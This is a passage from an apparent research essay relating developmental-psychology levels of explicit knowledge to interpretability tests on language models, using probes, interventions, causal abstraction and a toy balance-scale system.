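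Li and colleagues found that the second model may add facts from its own memory. They also showed that a tool could succeed without revealing anything new about the first model. They trained a model to reconstruct the original text from Llama's activations, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary Llama. The ordinary Llama did at least as well as Latent Interpretation Tuning on four of six kinds of question.

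An answer from such a tool is therefore poor evidence of what a model knows about itself, or even about the world. Inserted concepts could test these tools more fairly, because a tool that outputs "bread" when the text never mentions bread cannot have taken the word from the text.

### A report and a choice with the same source

Inserted concepts are artificial, and a model that can report them may still be unable to report what it ordinarily relies on. To test this ordinary kind of report, Atkinson and colleagues returned to the models they had trained on preferences like Gregor Samsa's and measured how similar the models' internal processing was when they made choices and when they described their preferences.

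They confined each preference to a small set of additional weights and estimated how much each part of the set contributed to making choices and to describing the preference. The average similarity between the two patterns of contribution was 0.34 for the models that described their preferences accurately and 0.08 for those that did not, although all of them chose well. Describing depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but it depended most on layer 49 in the others.

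Nobody needs to understand or check what the model says to compute the score, which would be useful when the model's claims are hard to verify. So far, the score works only for knowledge that researchers have confined to a small set of weights they can switch on and off.

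## Can the levels be restated as tests on internal states?

Karmiloff-Smith, like Dienes and Perner, defined levels by what people can do with a piece of knowledge, and all three had to infer the internal states behind it. Researchers can now read and alter the internal states of language models and, to some extent, brains. If each level matched a particular result of such experiments, psychologists could look for them in systems that cannot speak or whose reports are hard to trust.

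The table compares the main cases. Some entries under Karmiloff-Smith come from Dienes and Perner's translation of her levels. Neither account was designed for language models, so the levels in the last three rows are only the nearest fit.

| Case | What showed the knowledge | What failed to show it | Karmiloff-Smith's level | Dienes and Perner's level | Decoding or intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
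| French articles, about age seven | Needless repairs | Explanations | E1 | Predication explicit, factuality implicit | None |
| Uneven blocks, about age six | Balancing with eyes closed | Balancing with eyes open | I, overridden by an E1 rule | Predication implicit in the routine | None |
| False belief, about age three | Looks | Answers and bets | I | Predication implicit | None |
| Conservation and equations | Gestures, ratings of solutions | Words | E1 | Factuality implicit | None |
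| Artificial grammars | Answers called guesses | Confidence | Not assigned | Predication explicit, attitude implicit | None |
| Masked pictures, viewers above chance | Guesses | Ratings of visibility | Not assigned | Property explicit | Decoding |
| Masked pictures, viewers at chance | Brain activity | Guesses | None | None | Decoding |
| Tool requests in Llama | A probe | The model's answers | None | None | Decoding |
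| Trained preferences in Qwen3, early in training | Choices | Descriptions | I | Predication implicit | Intervention |
| Inserted concepts in Qwen | "Yes" to detecting a thought | Naming the concept | None | Possibly a thought about its own state, without the content | Intervention |

None of the studies of children recorded or altered an internal state. The studies that did mostly left out the behavioural tests that separate one level from the next. Atkinson and colleagues came closest to combining the two in their work on trained preferences, where they measured choices and descriptions and altered the weights behind them.

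### A toy system with two states

A hypothetical system that judges a balance scale illustrates how the kinds of evidence differ. Of its two internal states, h1 holds the right side's torque (weight times distance) minus the left's, and h2 holds the right side's weight minus the left's. The system puts its hand under the side it predicts will drop, which is the right if h1 is positive and the left if h1 is negative. When someone asks which side will go down, it answers "right" if h2 is positive and "left" if h2 is negative.

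Suppose there are three weights at distance 2 on the left and two at distance 4 on the right. The torques are 6 and 8, so h1 is 2 and the hand correctly goes to the right. The right side has one fewer weight, so h2 is −1 and the system says "left". The table shows what happens when a researcher alters one of the states, and what would happen if speech used h1 instead of h2.

| | h1 | h2 | Hand | Answer when speech reads h2 | Answer when speech reads h1 |
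|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing altered | 2 | −1 | Right | "Left" | "Right" |
| h1 set to −2 | −2 | −1 | Left | "Left" | "Left" |
| h2 set to 1 | 2 | 1 | Right | "Right" | "Right" |

A linear probe can read torque perfectly by using h1 and ignoring h2. It does equally well before and after speech gains access to h1, because h1 has not changed. The hand also behaves as before. The difference appears only in what the system says, or in whether its answer changes when someone alters h1. Carassa and Tirassa raised the same possibility about children, that the knowledge stays as it was and another process becomes able to use it.

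The answer alone can mislead, though. In the last row, altering h2 makes the system answer correctly while its speech still has no access to torque. The system can also answer wrongly when its speech does have some access. Suppose speech adds h1 and h2, and the right side now has one weight at distance 7. Then h1 is 1 and h2 is −2, so the total is −1 and the system wrongly says "left". Raising h1 to 3 makes the total 1 and changes the answer to "right", which shows that h1 does influence speech, but was too weak to change the original answer.

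An answer could also depend on h1 only indirectly. If the system watches its hand and names the side it went to, altering h1 will change the answer even though the answer is based only on the hand's position. A researcher could rule this out by holding the hand still.

### Five candidate tests

The levels suggest five tests, each of which asks for more than the one before.

| Test | Toy system | Nearest level for Karmiloff-Smith | Nearest level for Dienes and Perner |
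|---|---|---|---|
| An outside probe can read the information | Passes | None | None |
| Altering the state changes what one process does | Passes | I | Property explicit |
| Several processes can use the state for different purposes | Passes only if speech reads h1 | E1 | Predication explicit |
| Reports follow an alteration of the state, and the system keeps facts apart from suppositions | Fails | E2/3 | Factuality explicit |
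| Reports also track how reliable the state is and whose it is | Fails | No separate level | Attitude and self explicit |

Viewers who perform at chance on masked pictures pass the first test, so passing it does not show that knowledge is at any of the levels. A child's feel for a block would pass the second test.

The third test depends on what counts as a separate process. Three-year-olds in the false-belief task looked at the correct place, and some also moved the mat there. If looking and moving are two processes, the expectation behind them would qualify for E1, although Dienes and Perner put it at the lowest level. A researcher would have to decide in advance which processes are separate, for reasons that don't depend on the results.

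For E1, Karmiloff-Smith required access to the parts of a routine, so access by several processes is not enough. If h1 is 2, the speech process can use it to produce the answer "right", but that value doesn't show whether the torques were 8 and 6 or 10 and 8. The system resembles the children in Pine and Messer's studies who could say where to put a beam but not why. To explain that distance makes up for weight, it would need to use distance and weight separately. The researcher should therefore alter the parts too, for example by changing only the distance and checking whether the explanation changes.

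A change in the report is also not enough to pass the fourth test. A masked "butter" changes what people guess even though they don't represent that the word appeared. The toy system has only one torque state, so if it imagined moving a weight, the imagined torque would replace the real one and the hand would move to catch a side that isn't about to drop. The system needs a marker for whether h1 concerns the real scale or a supposed one. Switching the marker to "supposed" without changing h1 should stop the hand and change "the right side will go down" to "the right side would go down". None of the studies in the first table altered such a marker.

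Reliability requires another state. If the researcher blurs the system's view of the distances, h1 will often be wrong, and a system that tracks its reliability should become less sure before anyone tells it about its mistakes. To test ownership, the researcher could put two such systems side by side, alter h1 in one of them, and ask each which of them has the altered state. Qwen did poorly on a similar question about inserted thoughts.

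In *Mental Explicitness*, Steiner points out that the criteria for an explicit attitude, such as conscious access and voluntary control, differ from those for explicit content. To pass the fifth test, the system therefore has to represent its own relation to the information about torque, and better access to that information is not enough.

### A new record or a new reader

If children copy a routine and keep the original, as Karmiloff-Smith thought, the fourth test could give the wrong result when the researcher alters the original. Suppose the toy system copies the connections that compute torque, and the copy produces a third state, h3, which the system uses to speak. Altering h1 now changes only what the hand does, and altering h3 changes only the spoken answer. A researcher who knew only about h1 would conclude that the system could not talk about torque.

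This complication helps distinguish two accounts that the children's behaviour could not separate. If speech now draws on the old state, altering h1 changes both what the hand does and the spoken answer. If speech draws on a new record instead, one can change without the other.

The system might also have learned about torque separately, as a child might from a teacher. An error in the original routine could help distinguish this from copying the routine. Suppose the routine always treats distance 4 as distance 3. In the first problem, it calculates 6 on both sides, and the hand waits in the middle. If the system later says that this scale will balance, it probably copied the routine along with its error. If it says "right", it probably learned the rule elsewhere or has since corrected the error.

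### Readers, functions and costs

The first obstacle is that a researcher's probe is not part of the system, so the system may not be able to use the information the probe decodes. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the analogy of an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone who has the key and the means to decrypt it. Similarly, the signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but only a complicated decoder, such as the rest of a person's visual system, could extract it.

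The second obstacle is that a representation must have the function of indicating something, and correlation cannot establish that function. Baker and colleagues give the example of a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. Its activity correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture, and these correlations do not determine which of the three it represents.

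Altering a state narrows down what it could represent, but doesn't always leave only one possibility. Since h1 guides only the hand, it could represent "more torque on the right" or "put the hand on the right". Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small, dark, moving spots and helps the frog catch prey, but they still disagree about what the activity represents.

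*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) takes three criteria for representation from earlier work by Harding. The state must carry information about something, the system must use that information for its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent it. If a researcher sets h1 to −2, the hand goes to the wrong side, and it is natural to say that the system now misrepresents the torque. But one could also say that h1 means "torque, except when a researcher interferes", in which case there is no misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues think that misrepresentation depends on sometimes preferring a simpler description of a system to one that fits every case. The system's history may help justify that preference, for example if training corrected h1 whenever it did not match the torque.

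Perner and Dienes also require knowledge to have a proper causal origin, such as perception. A state that a researcher has set by hand lacks this origin, so it would not be knowledge in their sense even if it were accurate. Altering states can still test how a system uses a representation.

The third obstacle is the effort a system needs to use its information. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, ties explicitness to how readily a system can use information, rather than to whether the information is present. For example, "√1764" determines the number 42, but most people have to work it out, whereas they can read "42" at once. On this view, explicitness is a matter of degree and depends on who is reading.

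Suppose the toy system had no h1 and stored only the weights and distances. These determine the torque, but no linear probe could always tell which side has more of it. With two weights at distance 4 on the left and one at distance 5 on the right, the left side goes down (8 against 5). With five at distance 1 on the left and four at distance 2 on the right, the right side goes down (5 against 8). In both problems the right side has one weight fewer and its weights are one step further out, so any linear combination of these two differences has the same value for both. Using separate coefficients for each side does not help, because the probe must also get the mirror images of these problems right.

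A process that can multiply would still find the torque, but it would need an extra step. A linear probe is therefore a reasonable first measure of how much processing it takes to use the information, although the system's own processes may be able to do more than a weighted sum, or may lack the connections to do even that. The same knowledge could also count as explicit or implicit depending on how many steps the researchers allow. Early in training, for example, Qwen3 described its preferences much better when it could write out its reasoning first.

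### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal method for running the second and third tests on neural networks. Researchers write down a simple causal model of how the network might solve a task, then check whether altering the network has the same effects as altering the model. The usual alteration is an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's state from a run on one input into a run on another.

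In the toy system, a researcher might hypothesize that the hand depends only on the difference in torque. A second problem has two weights at distance 5 on the left and three at distance 3 on the right. The torques are 10 and 9, so h1 is −1 and h2 is 1. The hand goes left and the system says "right". If the researcher copies h1 from this problem into the first one, the hand should switch to the left and the answer should stay "left". Copying h2 should change only the answer. Both predictions are correct, so the hypothesis passes.

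Real networks seldom keep each quantity in its own unit. Suppose one unit holds h1 + h2 and another holds h1 − h2. In the first problem the units hold 1 and 3, and in the second they hold 0 and −2. Copying either unit alone would mix torque with weight. Instead, the researcher converts the units' values into h1 and h2, copies h1 from the second problem into the first, and converts back, which gives −2 and 0. This conversion is called an alignment map. Researchers usually train the map to make the network's behaviour match the algorithm, and measure success by the share of interchange interventions that produce the predicted output.

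The difficulty is that a powerful enough map can do the algorithm's work. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there are no limits on the map, any network can match any algorithm for a task under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
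- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to accommodate the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right outputs for the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why this works. The map can decode the input from the network's state, compute what the algorithm would output, and select a state that leads to the same output. The network doesn't need any state whose function is to represent the algorithm's intermediate steps.

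In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues went further than the theorem and found close matches even in networks that could not do the task. In one task, a language model reads that two people found something and that one of them gave it to someone, and has to name the other of the two. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which records the order in which the names appear. With a complex map, this algorithm matched randomly initialised models almost perfectly, before they had learned anything. With linear maps, the match improved roughly as the model did, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

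The claim that "speech uses torque" is therefore not yet testable. With an unrestricted map, a researcher could confirm it even for a system that answers correctly by some other route. Researchers can make the claim testable by restricting either the maps or what counts as a reader.

### Restricting the maps

Allowing only linear maps blocks the proof, and there is some evidence that networks store many quantities linearly. But researchers have also found quantities that networks store nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues could give no principled reason for choosing one degree of complexity over another, and researchers who use probes face the same choice.

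Even a linear map can make it look as if a property controls a network's output when it doesn't. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that such a map can join two unrelated directions in the network's states, one that separates the inputs by the property and one that controls the output. The map uses the first direction to push the second.

The toy system is vulnerable to this. In a problem with three weights at distance 3 on the left and one at distance 3 on the right, h1 is −6, h2 is −2 and the system says "left". Suppose the researcher's map describes the state by h1 and h2 − h1, which is 4 here. Copying an h1 of 2 from the original problem while keeping the second number at 4 makes h2 equal to 6, and the system says "right", as one would expect if speech used torque. But speech still reads only h2, and changing h1 under this map also changed h2.

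Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in real language models. In one model, they could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, a rule that English does not have. In another, Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for the carry in two-digit addition. Copying "no carry" from another sum changed the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as if it had skipped the carry. But removing the two dimensions that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The same kind of map could also tie the carry to changes other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do. The small drop in accuracy is strong evidence that the model does not need these dimensions, though models can sometimes compensate for a removed part.

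Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map exists, because the map gives researchers control over the network. They argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging whether each pair is the same, she should be able to do it with arrows too, provided she can tell "up" from "down". Complex maps can fail this requirement. In the 2025 experiments, the near-perfect match disappeared when the names in the test differed from those in training.

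Requiring a map to generalise rules out maps that merely memorised the training examples, but not parasites. The toy map above would work on many new problems, and the real maps succeeded on examples outside their training data. Geiger and colleagues also want the algorithm to use vehicles "native to how the system works", meaning states that the system relies on. This is closer to what a test for the levels requires, but researchers can apply it only if they know which of the system's own processes use a state.

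### Restricting the readers

Instead of limiting the map, a researcher could count information as available to speech only if it reaches speech through the system's actual connections. In the toy system, the connection from h1 to speech has a weight of zero. A probe restricted to what reaches speech would correctly find h2 and no torque, without the researcher having to alter anything. This reply works best for language models, where the levels have the shortest history, because their connections are known exactly, while those of a brain are mostly not known in enough detail.

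Baker and colleagues distinguish three ways researchers use the word "representation". At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a format that some reader could use. Researchers typically test for this with linear decoding. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state, which researchers typically test by altering it. The levels suit different purposes, and Baker and colleagues neither rank them nor treat each as containing the one before.

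Their scheme explains why people can agree on the result of a probe but disagree about what the system represents. It helps less with the psychologists' levels, because everything from a child's feel for a block to "I know that this is a cat" would fall under Level 3. However, they say that use can mean an effect on another internal process, such as memory, even if behaviour doesn't change. Dividing Level 3 by which processes use the state, and for what, would give something like the last four of the five tests.

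Level 2 may still matter for what a system can learn next. A single new connection would give the toy system's speech access to h1, whereas a system that stored only weights and distances would also have to learn to multiply. But a format that looks usable to a researcher may be hard for the system to use for something new. Baker and colleagues cite research on monkeys that control devices through brain implants. It suggests that the activity patterns that work well are mostly ones the monkeys' brains already produce.

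Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, asks what separates knowing a rule from merely behaving in accordance with it. Budding adapts the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. On this account, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single internal cause, a "causal common factor", produces all the responses the rule covers. Inputs with similar meanings must also share something that leads the system to process them through that cause.

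Altering the system can reveal the difference. With one to five weights at one to five distances on each side, there are 625 possible problems. A system that had memorised the right answer to each would behave identically to the toy system. Altering one memorised entry would change one answer, whereas reversing the sign of h1 in the toy system sends the hand to the wrong side on every problem that does not balance.

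Budding's main example is a method by Meng and colleagues for editing facts in a language model. After they edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin instead of Paris, its output described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. The edit also changed related sentences, which suggests that these have a common cause and are not a list of memorised phrases. Davies had doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions, because a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in each context. Budding replies that similar representations for similar inputs are enough if they lead to the same processing. Budding regards the evidence as preliminary.

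Tacit knowledge fits Karmiloff-Smith's level I well and would make it more precise. On Davies's account, a child with one routine for each use of "un" would have tacit knowledge of a rule, while a child with many separate entries would not. But tacit knowledge does not reach E1, because a common cause may serve only one process. For example, all the evidence about the edited model comes from the words it produced, so the same fact could have affected many sentences without becoming available for anything else.

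Budding also distinguishes tacit from explicit knowledge partly by how much work an observer must do to find the rule. By that standard, a better tool could make knowledge more explicit without any change in the system. For Karmiloff-Smith, and for Dienes and Perner, knowledge becomes more explicit only through a change in the knower.
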